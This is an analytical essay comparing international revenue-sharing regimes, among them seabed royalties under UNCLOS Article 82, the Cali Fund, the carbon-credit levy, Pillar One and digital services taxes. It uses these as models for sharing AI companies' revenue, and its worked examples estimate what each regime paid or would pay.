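Article 82 came out of a bargain in the UNCLOS negotiations. Countries with broad continental shelves wanted rights to the seabed beyond 200 nautical miles, while landlocked states and those with short coastlines wanted everything past that line to belong to the Area. The broad-shelf states got the rights and agreed to share some of the proceeds. The International Seabed Authority's *Implementation of Article 82 of the United Nations Convention* (2013), the report of a workshop in Beijing, calls the payment a "quid pro quo" for the smaller Area.

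A coastal state owes nothing for the first five years of production at a site. In the sixth year it owes 1 percent of the value or volume of output. The rate then rises by one percentage point a year to 7 percent in the twelfth year and stays at that level. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral is exempt.

The broad-shelf states got their side of the bargain first, with recognised rights to the outer shelf since UNCLOS took effect. The states they owe cannot withdraw those rights if the money never comes. The United States published the limits of its outer shelf in 2023 without joining UNCLOS, so it claims the seabed but owes nothing under Article 82.

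No payment is due yet, because nobody has produced oil or minerals from the outer shelf. The first payment is likely to come from Bay du Nord, an oil project about 500 kilometres off Newfoundland led by Norway's Equinor. The project received its last regulatory approval on 20 November 2026, and Equinor will decide in 2027 whether to build it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bay du Nord oil project clears final regulatory hurdle* (2026). If oil flows in 2031 as planned, Canada will first owe money on the project's 2036 output.

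### One field's payments

The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Bay du Nord Project* (2026) estimates reserves of nearly 430 million barrels and 20 years of operations. Natural Resources Canada's *Bay du Nord agreement advances responsible energy development in Canada* (2026) gives a capacity of 160,000 to 175,000 barrels a day. At that rate the reserves would last only about seven years, so for operations to last 20 years, output has to fall steeply after an early peak. The table assumes 160,000 barrels a day for two years, then a decline of 15 percent a year, and a constant price of US$70 a barrel.

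| Year of production | Output (million barrels) | Value (US$ million) | Rate | Payment (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 244.5 | 17,115 | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 30.5 | 2,134 | 1% | 21 |
| 7 | 25.9 | 1,814 | 2% | 36 |
| 8 | 22.0 | 1,542 | 3% | 46 |
| 9 | 18.7 | 1,311 | 4% | 52 |
| 10 | 15.9 | 1,114 | 5% | 56 |
| 11 | 13.5 | 947 | 6% | 57 |
| 12 | 11.5 | 805 | 7% | 56 |
| 13–20 | 47.4 | 3,318 | 7% | 232 |
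| Total | 430.0 | 30,100 | 1.9% on average | 557 |

A 7 percent royalty collects less than 2 percent of the oil's value because 57 percent of the oil comes out before any royalty is due. If the field produced the same amount every year, Canada would owe $1.26 billion, more than twice as much. Negotiators wanted investors to recover their costs before the charge began, but they set the rates by the calendar rather than by a project's earnings, which a rent tax uses.

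Even in the best year, $57 million would be less than one cent per person worldwide. Provincial officials have said the total could reach C$1 billion. The total in the example is about C$780 million at C$1.40 to the US dollar, and it would reach C$1 billion at an oil price of $90.

### Who pays, and how the money moves

Article 82 binds Canada, not Equinor, and lets Canada decide who bears the cost. Terrell notes in *International Royalties on the Extended Continental Shelf* that this raises separate questions for Canada, the province and the company. Newfoundland and Labrador expects up to C$6.4 billion in direct revenue from the first phase and has long argued that the federal government should cover the treaty payments.

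In March 2026, Canada's federal government agreed to pay the UN fees for the Bay du Nord oil project. CP24's *Ottawa agrees to cover Bay du Nord oil project's UN fees* (2026) quotes Danielle LaBrash, an analyst at the International Institute for Sustainable Development, who calls this a subsidy to an oil company. Her case is strong, because the offshore regulator had warned bidders about the charge before they bought exploration rights. Since the Norwegian state owns most of Equinor, the project's operator, some of the benefit would end up in Norway's oil fund.

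An economic argument for having the government pay is that royalties can make companies abandon old fields early, and this royalty is highest when a field is old. But Canada could also avoid that problem by charging Equinor through a tax on profits.

Canada's promise is good news for the recipients, although a finance ministry spokesman said any payment would be "subject to negotiations". There is plenty to negotiate, because Article 82 does not define its main terms:

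- "Value" could mean the price of the oil or what is left after costs. Negotiators in the 1970s considered net value but thought gross value simpler, since countries keep their accounts differently. If the oil sold for $70 and cost $45 to produce, a charge on net value would raise only 36 percent as much.
- "Site" could mean a well, a field or a whole development. Equinor plans to connect several fields to one production vessel. Suppose a second field opens in year 6 and produces $1.4 billion of oil in year 12. Canada would owe $98 million on that oil if both fields count as one site, but only $28 million if the second field gets its own five free years.
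- A state may pay "in kind", by handing over oil. The ISA has no means of storing or selling it, and the Beijing workshop's experts wanted states to pay in money.

The coastal state will largely interpret these terms for itself. The Beijing experts described the ISA as a "receiver" of payments rather than a "collector", with no express power to check a state's figures. They rejected a formal agreement between the ISA and each coastal state in favour of voluntary guidance. The ISA could report that a payment had not arrived, but it could not audit an oil company or bill Canada.

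Even the seabed that Article 82 covers is not fully settled. The International Seabed Authority (2026) reports that only 20 of its members had deposited charts of their shelf limits with it by March 2026, and Canada was not among them.

The ISA has to divide the money it receives among UNCLOS members by "equitable sharing criteria" that favour developing countries, especially the poorest and the landlocked. Its members have not adopted those criteria. They could borrow one of the formulas the ISA has studied for seabed mining, but they would first have to decide whether the ISA may deduct its costs. Under Article 82, states pay "through" the ISA, and this wording suggests that the money belongs to the recipients from the start.

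## Results so far of levies on genetic data, carbon credits and digital profits

Like AI revenue, a gene sequence or a search engine's profit can move to another country almost instantly, whereas oil on the outer continental shelf stays in place while countries negotiate how to share the money. Governments have tried to charge companies for several things that move this easily, with very uneven results.

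### Seeds and the plant treaty

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture dates from 2001 and has 155 members. It gives plant breeders access to a shared pool of seeds and other material from 35 groups of food crops and 29 forage species. A company that sells a new variety bred from this pool may owe money to the Benefit-sharing Fund, which pays for crop projects in developing countries.

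Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025) describes two ways to pay. Under the first, a company pays 0.77 percent of its sales of the new variety, but only if it restricts others' use of that variety for research and breeding. Under the second, it pays 0.5 percent of its sales of all varieties of that crop, whether or not they contain anything from the pool.

Suppose a company sells $100 million of wheat seed a year, including $10 million of a variety bred from the pool. It owes $77,000 under the first option if it restricts the variety and nothing if it doesn't, compared with $500,000 under the second. The second option is cheaper only if restricted varieties from the pool make up more than 65 percent of the company's wheat sales, so most companies have no reason to choose it.

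The fund had received $36.9 million by May 2025, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's paper *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025). Hardly any of it came from the companies that use the seeds.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from governments and the European Commission | $33.1 million | 90% |
| A UN agricultural development fund | $1.5 million | 4.1% |
| Gifts from seed industry associations | $1.4 million | 3.8% |
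| Payments from seed users | $0.8 million | 2.2% |

One Dutch company, Nunhems, made almost nine-tenths of the users' payments. Norway's government gave 14 times as much as all the users together.

Breeding a new variety can take more than ten years, so the fund was bound to start slowly. But European breeders mostly protect their varieties with plant breeders' rights, and they owe nothing when they do, because those rights leave competitors free to breed from the varieties. Companies can also avoid the contract by using their own seed collections. An undated FAO working paper quotes an earlier finding that there were "low limits" on what users could realistically be expected to pay.

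Governments began trying to fix this in 2013. The talks collapsed in 2019, restarted in 2022 and failed again in Lima in November 2025, after 14 meetings of a working group. Developing countries wanted all users to pay a subscription and the contract to require payment for genetic data as well as seeds. Many rich countries wanted to let companies pay for single samples instead, and some insisted that payments for data stay voluntary. They also wanted to add many more crops to the pool, which they thought would attract more paying users. Some proposed rates differed tenfold.

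On the last evening, the chair proposed adopting a new contract immediately and settling the rates at the next meeting. Developing countries refused because they had received the text late and only in English, and would have had to accept it without knowing the rates. Their distrust was reasonable, since they had shared their seeds for about two decades while users paid about $44,000 a year. The crops already in the pool had attracted very few paying users, though the rich countries' theory might still be right.

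### Genetic data and the Cali Fund

Drug and cosmetics companies develop products using public databases of genetic sequences from plants, animals, fungi and microbes. A company that can download a plant's sequence may not need its seed. In November 2024, members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) agreed to create the Cali Fund so that companies could share some of their income from this data.

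Under CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), a company that uses genetic data directly or indirectly "should" pay 1 percent of its profits or 0.1 percent of its revenue if it exceeds at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Universities and public databases don't have to pay. At least half of the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities.

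If companies can choose between paying 1 percent of profit and 0.1 percent of revenue, the most profitable ones will pay the smallest share of their profits. A company that makes $50 million on sales of $1 billion would choose the profit rate and pay $500,000, or 1 percent of its profit. One that makes $400 million on the same sales would choose the revenue rate and pay $1 million, or 0.25 percent of its profit. A rent tax takes a larger share from more profitable companies. Mongabay's *UN biodiversity Decision 16/2 is unencumbered by economic thinking* (2025) makes the related criticism that a product with $1 billion in sales owes $1 million whether or not it is patented, although much of the rent comes from the patent.

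The list of sectors that may benefit from genetic data covers related information and technical services, "including artificial intelligence". If OpenAI counted as a user, its results for the third quarter of 2026 would imply a payment of $10 million under the revenue rate and nothing under the profit rate, because it made a loss. But most of its revenue has little to do with genes. Before the end of COP17, the biodiversity summit in October 2026, its president asked ministers whether companies should be able to count only products that use genetic data, according to CBD's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*. That would be fairer, but auditors would have to work out which products those are.

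An analysis for the CBD in 2024 estimated that the fund could raise between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. By 20 October 2026, after 20 months, it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Prozomix paid $5,000, E-BIOM $1,085 and TierraViva AI $1,000. Two other companies had pledged another $3,571.

TierraViva AI, a British start-up that uses AI to support conservation, made the first payment into the Cali Fund, although it was too small for the rule to apply. Its chief executive called the payment an "ice-breaker", according to Carbon Brief's *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* (2025).

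The large companies did not join even when a government asked them to lead. *Revealed* (Dwyer, 2025) used emails released under Britain's freedom of information law to show that officials approached the drugmakers AstraZeneca and GSK before the fund opened, but neither committed to paying. Based on their 2024 results, AstraZeneca might have paid £41 million to £66 million a year and GSK £31 million to £35 million.

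Companies say they want to know how the fund will spend the money, and they worry that a country could charge them again for the same data. The fund is supposed to certify that each contributor has paid its share for the year, but national authorities may not recognise the certificate. Drug companies also say that the rates could slow research.

The most convincing explanation is competition, since a company that pays has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and no country has passed a law to encourage or require payment. Many African and Latin American countries wanted a binding rule in 2024. Britain's drug industry association lobbied for a voluntary one, and later said the fund's design made it unlikely to attract significant contributors. Consultants for the British government had found that all three compulsory charges they studied would do some harm to innovation, with a levy on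 profits doing the least.

Governments were supposed to set firm rates and thresholds at COP17. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts there. But the president's draft on genetic data, the CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the 2024 rates as a suggestion and left further work on the mechanism to a new working group, which would report to the next summit in 2028. The draft would let the fund issue temporary certificates in the meantime and start spending before 2028, the latter only if it first raised $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received.

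The draft's spending formula would give little weight to poverty. Of every $100 that went directly to countries, $70 would depend on their biodiversity, $20 would be split equally and $10 would depend on income. That weighting makes sense for a fund that rewards countries for protecting nature.

### The Adaptation Fund's share of carbon credits

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, limited rich countries' emissions but let them meet part of their targets by buying carbon credits from projects in developing countries. A wind farm in India, for example, could earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoided. A UN board issued the credits and put 2 percent of them into an account for the Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change. Projects in the least developed countries were exempt from this levy.

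A project that earned a million credits therefore received 980,000, and the fund received 20,000. Nobody had to send a bill or audit a company's profits. Developers couldn't avoid the levy by moving, because a credit was worthless under the treaty until the board issued it.

The World Bank began selling the fund's credits in May 2009 and had raised about $190 million by the end of 2012. Sales since then have brought the total to only somewhat more than $200 million. The price of a credit fell from around €12 in 2010 to less than 50 cents by early 2013. The fund's 20,000 credits from the example would have brought in €240,000 at €12 each, but only €8,000 at 40 cents.

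European companies were the main buyers of the carbon credits, because EU law let them use the credits to meet their emissions limits. A weak economy then reduced the companies' emissions, projects produced far more credits than the companies needed, and the EU restricted which credits they could use after 2012. The levy still automatically took 2 percent of the credits, but it raised little money because they had become nearly worthless.

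The Adaptation Fund has depended mainly on government donations since then. In 2021, donors pledged a record $356 million at a single climate summit, more than the levy had raised in total. Pledges in 2024 and 2025 were less than half the fund's $300 million annual target. The levy's replacement under the Paris Agreement takes 5 percent of new credits instead of 2 percent, but the income will still depend on demand for those credits.

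The levy worked even though the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, because Europe supplied most of the demand for credits. Its main weakness as a model for AI is that AI companies need nothing from a UN board to sell their services. Another is that developing countries bore part of the cost. Chinese projects earned more than half of the credits, so some of the money that other developing countries received came from China rather than from rich countries.

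### Pillar One and one company's profits

Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office or factory. A search company or AI developer can earn a lot of money in a country without one. In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a plan to change this, negotiated through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries.

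The part of the plan called Pillar One would give customers' countries the right to tax some of the profits of the largest multinationals. It would apply to companies with more than €20 billion in annual revenue and a profit margin above 10 percent, and would exempt mining, oil extraction and regulated financial services. The profit to be shared, known as Amount A, is:

Amount A = 0.25 × (profit − 0.10 × revenue)

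The 10 percent allowance only roughly approximates a normal return, because a company that needs a lot of capital may need a higher margin to earn that return, while a company with few assets may need a much lower one.

In the NVIDIA quarter described earlier, operating profit was $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. If operating profit approximates the pre-tax profit that the formula uses, subtracting the allowance of $11.6 billion would leave $65.9 billion. Twenty-five percent of that is $16.5 billion. A country with 1 percent of NVIDIA's sales could tax $165 million of this, and at a tax rate of 25 percent it would collect $41 million for the quarter. The treaty would reduce that amount if the country already taxed much of NVIDIA's profit.

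That is a lot of money for one quarter, but it would go to the countries where the customers are. Chad buys few AI chips, so it would receive almost nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI wouldn't owe anything on their 2026 results so far, because neither has a margin near 10 percent. The negotiators anticipated that a large company could hide a very profitable business behind a less profitable one. Amazon's overall margin was below 10 percent in 2021, so they included a rule that could apply the formula to a division such as Amazon Web Services on its own.

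To avoid taxing the same profit twice, Pillar One would have required countries that already taxed a company's profit to give up tax on some of it. For many of the companies, this would have been the United States. If half of NVIDIA's customers were abroad and the United States taxed all of NVIDIA's profit at 21 percent, the United States would lose about $1.7 billion in tax for the quarter. It would recover some of this by taxing foreign companies, but few foreign companies are as profitable as NVIDIA.

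The treaty also could not take effect without the United States. It gave countries points according to how many of the affected companies had their headquarters there, and needed ratification by at least 30 countries together holding at least 600 of the 999 points. The United States had 486, so all the other countries combined had only 513. As with the seabed treaty, U.S. ratification would have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

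Pillar One of the OECD tax deal has not raised any money. The OECD had estimated that it would increase tax revenue worldwide by $17 billion to $32 billion a year, partly by moving profits out of places that barely tax them. The treaty text was ready in October 2023, but there was hardly any prospect of ratification by January 20, 2025, when President Trump declared that the deal had "no force or effect" in the United States unless Congress acted.

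The 600-point threshold guarded against a treaty without the United States. Such a treaty would have bound the other countries to give up their own taxes on digital companies, while the companies with most of the profits might have faced double taxation. A lower threshold would have brought the treaty into force sooner, but it would not have made the United States share its tax revenue.

### National digital services taxes

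Several countries had already stopped waiting and introduced their own taxes. Britain's digital services tax, which began in April 2020, takes 2 percent of the revenue that search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies to groups with more than £500 million of worldwide revenue from these services and more than £25 million from British users. The first £25 million from British users is exempt, so a company that earns £1,025 million from them owes £20 million.

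Britain's digital services tax raised £358 million in its first year, about 30 percent more than forecast, and five companies paid 90 percent of it. Receipts reached £678 million in 2023–24. Such taxes are as easy to collect as a royalty, and the companies don't want to lose a large market. Britain's experience suggests that a country where these companies only have customers can still collect a modest charge if it is rich and has many of those customers.

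Digital services taxes share a royalty's main fault, which is that they take the largest share of profit from companies with low margins, although Britain lets such companies calculate the tax differently. Companies also pass on the cost. Google added a 2 percent fee to advertisements shown in Britain, and Amazon raised its fees for British sellers, so local businesses paid some of a tax aimed at foreign companies.

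The United States considers digital services taxes discriminatory because most of the companies that pay them are American. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries that levied them. India abolished its remaining digital tax, a levy on online advertising, that April. Canada dropped its 3 percent tax on June 29, one day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada's parliamentary budget office had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years.

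Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria kept their digital taxes through 2025, so American pressure does not always work. But in August 2025, Trump also threatened to restrict exports of American chips to countries with such taxes. This is especially serious for a country that wants to tax AI, including through a charge on tokens, because it may need those chips to run its own AI systems.

Existing digital services taxes don't necessarily cover AI subscriptions, and most of their revenue stays in the countries that collect it. Poorer countries can levy such taxes too. Kenya introduced a 1.5 percent tax in 2021, and in December 2024 replaced it with one equal to 3 percent of a foreign digital company's sales to Kenyans. But a country with a small market has less revenue to tax and would find American tariffs harder to resist.

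### The UN tax convention

Many developing countries wanted to move tax negotiations from the OECD to the UN, where they have a majority. In December 2024, the General Assembly approved the terms for negotiating a convention on tax cooperation by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions. The United States, Britain, Japan and Canada were among those that voted against the terms, and the American delegation walked out of the talks in February 2025.

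The negotiators are also working on a separate agreement about taxing cross-border services, which could cover AI subscriptions. It might let a country tax payments to a foreign company with no office there. The UN's model tax treaty has included an optional rule of this kind for automated digital services since 2021, but countries have to negotiate it with one another.

The General Assembly gave the negotiators until 2027 to finish, so in late 2026 no money could yet be raised under the convention. A majority can adopt a text without American support, but the convention would bind only the countries that join it. Members could agree on how to tax AI companies' local sales, and they might be harder to punish with tariffs if they acted together than Canada was on its own. But they could not make the United States share the tax it collects from companies based there.

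### Whether the new funds only need time

Defenders of the Cali Fund say it is too early to judge. Juliette Landry of the French research institute IDDRI told the news agency AFP that the small amount collected so far does not show whether the fund is a success or a failure. The CBD has pointed out that countries set the fund up very quickly. The table compares what each levy collected from the people or companies it was meant to charge.

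| Levy | Period | Collected |
|---|---|---|
| Plant treaty, payments from seed users | June 2006 to May 2025 | $0.8 million |
| Adaptation Fund, share of carbon credits | May 2009 to December 2012 | About $190 million |
| British digital services tax | First year, from April 2020 | £358 million |
| Cali Fund | February 2025 to October 2026 | $7,085 |

The Adaptation Fund first sold credits 12 years after the Kyoto Protocol, because governments had to ratify the treaty, build a registry and wait for projects to earn credits. Once the fund could sell its share, it raised money quickly. Britain's tax also raised a large sum in its first year. The plant treaty collected very little in 19 years, even allowing for the slow pace of plant breeding, because companies had legal ways to avoid paying. More time would not have helped Pillar One unless American politics had changed.

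The Cali Fund is much younger than the plant treaty's fund, and the companies expected to contribute already sell products, so they don't need another decade before they can pay. But they lack a reason to pay when their competitors don't, so national laws requiring payment would be a better sign of progress than a few more donations. Consultants to the British government estimated that a compulsory 1 percent levy on the profits of large British companies that depend on genetic data would raise about $85 million, roughly 12,000 times what the Cali Fund had received worldwide.

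## Comparing the regimes: why some paid and others stalled

The Cali Fund is nearly empty because companies are free to ignore it. Voluntary payment can't explain why the ISA has never collected a royalty, since a company mining under an ISA contract would have to pay. The table compares the regimes. For the joint oil zones, "paid across borders" means what each state received. The figures for Norway and Alaska include investment gains.

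| Regime | Agreed | First payment | Total collected | Paid across borders | Who could refuse to pay | Who could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep seabed (ISA) | 1982, rewritten 1994 | None | Nothing from mining | Nothing | States outside UNCLOS | The ISA, against its contractors |
| Outer shelf (Article 82) | 1982 | None, perhaps 2036 | Nothing | Nothing | In practice, any coastal state | Nobody directly |
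| Malaysia and Thailand | 1979 | 2005 | Probably billions of dollars | Half to each state | Either state, but drilling would stop | A joint authority |
| Timor Sea joint area | 2002 | 2004 | Roughly $25 billion | 90% to Timor-Leste, 10% to Australia | Either state, but drilling would stop | A joint authority, later Timor-Leste's regulator |
| Greater Sunrise | 2003, 2006 and 2018 | None | Nothing | Nothing | Either state, or companies by not investing | Timor-Leste's regulator |
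| Nigeria and São Tomé | 2001 | 2005 | About $195 million in bonuses | About $78 million to São Tomé | Either state, but exploration would stop | A joint authority |
| Levy on carbon credits | 1997 | 2009 | Just over $200 million | Most of it, to developing countries | States outside the Kyoto Protocol | The UN board that issued the credits |
| Plant treaty, seed users | 2001 | Between 2006 and 2025 | $0.8 million | Pooled with gifts for projects in developing countries | Most seed companies | Arbitrators, if a company had signed a contract |
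| Cali Fund | 2024 | 2025 | $7,085 | Nothing yet | Any company | Nobody, until countries pass laws |
| Pillar One | 2021 | None | Nothing | Nothing | The United States | Nobody |
| British digital services tax | 2020 | 2020–21 tax year | £358 million in the first year | Nothing | Companies, only by leaving the market | British tax officials |
| Norway's oil fund | 1990 | 1996, into the fund | Fund worth about $2.3 trillion | Nothing as a share of rent | Oil companies, only by leaving | The Norwegian state |
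| Alaska's Permanent Fund | 1976 | 1982, as a dividend | Fund worth $91 billion | Nothing | Oil companies, only by leaving | The state of Alaska |
| Chad's oil law | 1999 | 2003 | $4.4 billion by 2008 | Loan repayments only | Chad's government, by changing the law | The World Bank, for a while |

Four regimes moved substantial sums to other countries: three joint oil zones and the levy on carbon credits. In all four, another party could withhold something the payer needed. A rival claimant could leave an oil company without a secure licence, and a UN board could refuse to issue a credit. The International Seabed Authority can also withhold licences but has collected nothing, so this power alone does not guarantee payment.

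### The main payer could stay out

No world government can make a country join a treaty, so economists look for agreements that countries would keep out of self-interest. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out the usual test, which is that no member should gain by leaving and no outsider should gain by joining.

Suppose cutting pollution costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. If four countries cut together, each gets 12 at a cost of 10. If one leaves, the other three would get only 9 each, so they stop, and the country that left loses its gain of 2. In a group of five, a country that leaves can rely on the other four to continue. It then gets 12 without cutting, instead of a net 5, so it leaves. The agreement settles at four members, whether the world has ten countries or two hundred.

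Sharing rent is even harder than cutting pollution, which at least gives a country cleaner air. A country that gives up revenue gets nothing back unless the treaty offers something in exchange.

Pillar One fits this explanation best, because the profits existed, the text was ready and the United States could block it alone. The seabed regime fits less well, because nearly every other industrial state joined after 1994 and their companies haven't mined either. The carbon levy is a counterexample, since it raised money without the United States.

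The American refusal to join the treaty probably mattered more to seabed mining at the start. Gorham (1978), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, expected four groups of companies to mine first, all based in the United States with Japanese and European partners. He thought they would wait for a treaty or an American law to settle who owned the nodules. Congress passed such a law in 1980, but the companies still didn't mine. The refusal could be the main cause only if they would have been ready to mine at a profit under a treaty that the United States had joined.

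### The resource never became profitable

Companies in the 1970s built mining equipment, tested it at sea and processed tons of nodules, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, but could not produce metal more cheaply than mines on land. Löf, Ericsson and Löf (2022), in *Marine mining and its potential implications for low- and middle-income countries*, describe how interest faded in the 1980s, returned around 2010 near the end of a long boom in metal prices, and faded again when prices fell. The treaty's basic terms stayed the same after 1994, so prices explain the later rise and fall in interest better than the law.

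Contractors blame the missing mining code for their recent cutbacks. They may be partly right, because legal uncertainty is most likely to stop a mine that would barely make money anyway. The American licences had light terms, and nobody used them to mine. But most other countries rejected those licences, so their disuse doesn't show what companies would have done with low charges and secure rights.

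The Nigeria–São Tomé zone also fits, since companies found too little oil there to develop. Pillar One and the two funds for genetic resources do not, because the companies they were meant to charge were already making money.

Even a seabed regime could have paid under a different design. Glassner (1976), in *The Illusory Treasure of Davy Jones' Locker*, proposed that coastal states pay a percentage of the value of all oil and minerals extracted beyond 12 miles from shore or a depth of 200 metres, for 20 or 25 years. Norway was already pumping oil far beyond the 12-mile line, so a fund on those terms would have had income almost immediately.

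### Prior claims used up the revenue

No regime in the table has failed this way so far. Money in Chad's London account went to foreign lenders first, and the government still received far more than anyone had planned. In the six-mine forecast for the seabed, compensation and administration together take about a quarter of the royalties.

In its early years, seabed mining could leave the ISA with almost nothing to share. A single mine at full output, paying a 2 percent royalty, would bring in about $54 million a year. A quarter of that would go to compensation, and administrative costs of $40 million would use up the rest. Some governments might also want the royalties to cover repairs to environmental damage. African states insist that contractors should pay for those repairs instead, according to *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*.

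Compensation could also cost much more than a quarter. Nautilus Press' *United Nations Source Documents on Seabed Mining* (1974) includes a study of copper by the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). In its highest production scenario, the seabed would yield copper worth about $300 million in 1980, and developing countries would earn about $200 million less from their own copper exports. UNCTAD assumed that profits would be at most half of the mining companies' sales, or $150 million. Even if the companies gave up all of that profit, the exporters would still be $50 million short.

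Gorham explained why this could happen even if mining made the world richer overall. Much of the gain would go to buyers of cheaper metal, mostly in rich countries, and a charge on mining companies can't capture that share. Prior claims could therefore become the main obstacle if seabed mining were large enough to lower metal prices but not profitable enough to cover exporters' losses.

### Payment was voluntary or waited for later rules

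The Cali Fund and the plant treaty fit this explanation closely. The British digital services tax is a useful comparison because it also applies to companies whose income is hard to locate, but it is compulsory.

Yet voluntary payments do not always fail. Governments gave the plant treaty's fund about 40 times as much as seed users paid, although these gifts were not a share of anyone's rent. Governments may have given more because, unlike companies, they don't lose customers by giving money.

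Voluntary payment explains why some regimes stalled better than rules left for later do. The carbon levy and the Malaysia–Thailand zone both took more than a decade to set up, but they eventually paid. In both cases, sellers had to wait until governments finished the rules, which gave governments a reason to finish. The ISA lacks this pressure because nobody has to wait for it to agree on how to share its revenue before they can sell anything.

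### States could not agree on the division

ISA members have argued for years about sharing formulas and about whether to make cash payments or set up a common fund, but they have never had any money to distribute. Their disagreement may be as much a result of having no revenue as a cause of it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted representatives from 85 member states, about half the membership, at the July 2026 meeting of the Assembly, which must approve any sharing rules.

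States have also settled difficult financial questions when they expected money soon. *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (Sebenius 1984) studies how negotiators reached a sophisticated agreement on the finances of seabed mining and of the ISA's own mining company. The United States then rejected that agreement. Malaysia and Thailand agreed on equal shares long before they had any gas to sell. Australia and Timor-Leste have agreed three times on how to split Greater Sunrise, but the field has not yet produced any gas.

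The stalemate between Thailand and Cambodia is the best fit. The plant treaty's talks also failed, but the governments there disagreed mainly about what companies should pay, not about which countries should receive the money.

Low profitability best explains why the seabed account is empty. American refusal best explains why Pillar One stalled, and voluntary payment best explains the results of the two genetic funds. If mining begins, prior claims and disputes over how to divide the money could still delay seabed payments.

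### Collected and then lost

Chad and Timor-Leste collected billions of dollars, so their problem was different. When Chad abolished its Future Generations Fund, it had saved $36 million, less than 1 percent of the oil money it received by 2008. A stronger tax on the oil companies would have given the same government more to spend.

Elite capture and overspending also need different remedies. In Campos, the Brazilian oil town, officials were accused of diverting public money, which auditors and courts can investigate. Timor-Leste's parliament voted openly to withdraw more than the sustainable income, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with that. Chad had some of both problems, since its government changed the law to move money to the army and also overpaid for public works.

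In these cases, the regimes that collected money and then lost it were national, while most of those that never collected any were international. A national government can tax a company that operates on its territory, but no higher authority can reliably stop it from wasting the proceeds. An international fund may have strict spending rules but no power to tax. The Cali Fund, for example, has had no corruption scandal, but it has had only $7,085 to manage.

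### Agreeing before or after the money arrives

Two countries each have an even chance of becoming home to an industry that will earn 100. If they agree now to share equally, each is certain of 50, which a cautious government would prefer to a gamble between 100 and nothing. Once the industry has settled in one of them, sharing would require that country to give up 50 and get nothing in return, so it will refuse. It may also break an agreement it signed earlier.

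*The politics of international regime formation* (Young, 1989) asks why states succeed in creating institutions for some shared problems but fail for others. Part of the answer is the "veil of uncertainty". *International environmental agreements under uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2012) credits Na and Shin with a formal model in which uncertainty helps countries form agreements, and notes that later papers reached the same conclusion.

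Other kinds of uncertainty make agreement harder. In *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, Urpelainen (2012) argues that states prefer shallow commitments when they must change their policies to cooperate and don't know how much this will weaken their position if the deal fails. For instance, a country that gave up its own mining law to join a treaty might find it harder to bargain later.

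Opponents of early agreements can point to the forecasts governments had while negotiating the seabed treaty. John Mero, who appears twice in the table, ran a company that promoted ocean mining.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | John Mero | Five nodule mines by 1975 and perhaps 50 by 2000 |
| 1974 | UN Secretary-General | Six groups mining 15 million tons of nodules a year by 1985 |
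| 1974 | UN Secretary-General | $96 million a year for the ISA from one mine of 3 million tons, with a 36% return left for the company |
| 1974 | UNCTAD | Developing countries' export earnings $360 million lower in 1980 |
| 1977 | John Mero | Full-scale production within five to ten years |
| 1978 | Michael Gorham | Mining from the early 1980s, at 4 to 12 million tons a year in the first decade |

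None of this happened. Gorham reported that other researchers' estimates of the pre-tax return ranged from 9 to 112 percent, so careful readers could have seen how uncertain it was. The forecasters were less wrong about how much each person might receive. At $96 million per mine, 15 million tons would have brought the ISA $480 million a year, or about ten cents for each person alive in 1985. Even Mero warned that nodules would provide no more than a few cents per person in poorer countries, and called the larger hopes an illusion.

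The forecasts affected the treaty, which included a nickel ceiling to protect mines on land from seabed mining, an industry that didn't exist. The Secretary-General's 1974 report had advised that any rules be able to adapt to changing markets, but negotiators wrote fixed payment rates into the 1982 text. Governments had to remove both the ceiling and the rates in 1994.

The same negotiations also give some support to agreeing early. In August 1970, the United States turned Nixon's proposal into a draft treaty with a strong agency to collect revenue, according to Resources' *Draft Sea-Bed Convention*. The lawyer Aaron Danzig recalled hopes of sharing a resource that included an estimated 2.25 trillion barrels of oil. As countries learned where the oil was, they claimed it. Glassner cites an estimate that Canada alone would control nearly half of the potential oil and gas beyond 200 miles.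 The nodules remained common property, and nobody knew their value.

But the veil of uncertainty only partly explains this. Uncertainty helps when countries don't know who will win, and by the 1970s they had a good idea who would. Gorham could sort them into likely miners, countries with competing mines on land, and everyone else. They were still unsure how much money there would be, but that gave them less reason to insure one another than not knowing who would win.

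Governments have rewritten sharing rules both when money appeared and when it didn't. Chad broke its promise after oil revenue rose far above the forecast, and the seabed treaty's members cut back its terms when mining looked unprofitable. Formal models often leave out such changes. *Does the grand coalition form* (2026) assumes that countries fix the division when they sign and never revisit it, and acknowledges that allowing renegotiation would probably change some of its results materially.

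The early agreement between Malaysia and Thailand has lasted because each still needs the other's consent to sell gas from the disputed area. Chad, by contrast, stopped needing the World Bank once the pipeline was built. An early agreement therefore seems worth having mainly if the country that gains most will still need something from the others when the money arrives.

### Limits of the comparison

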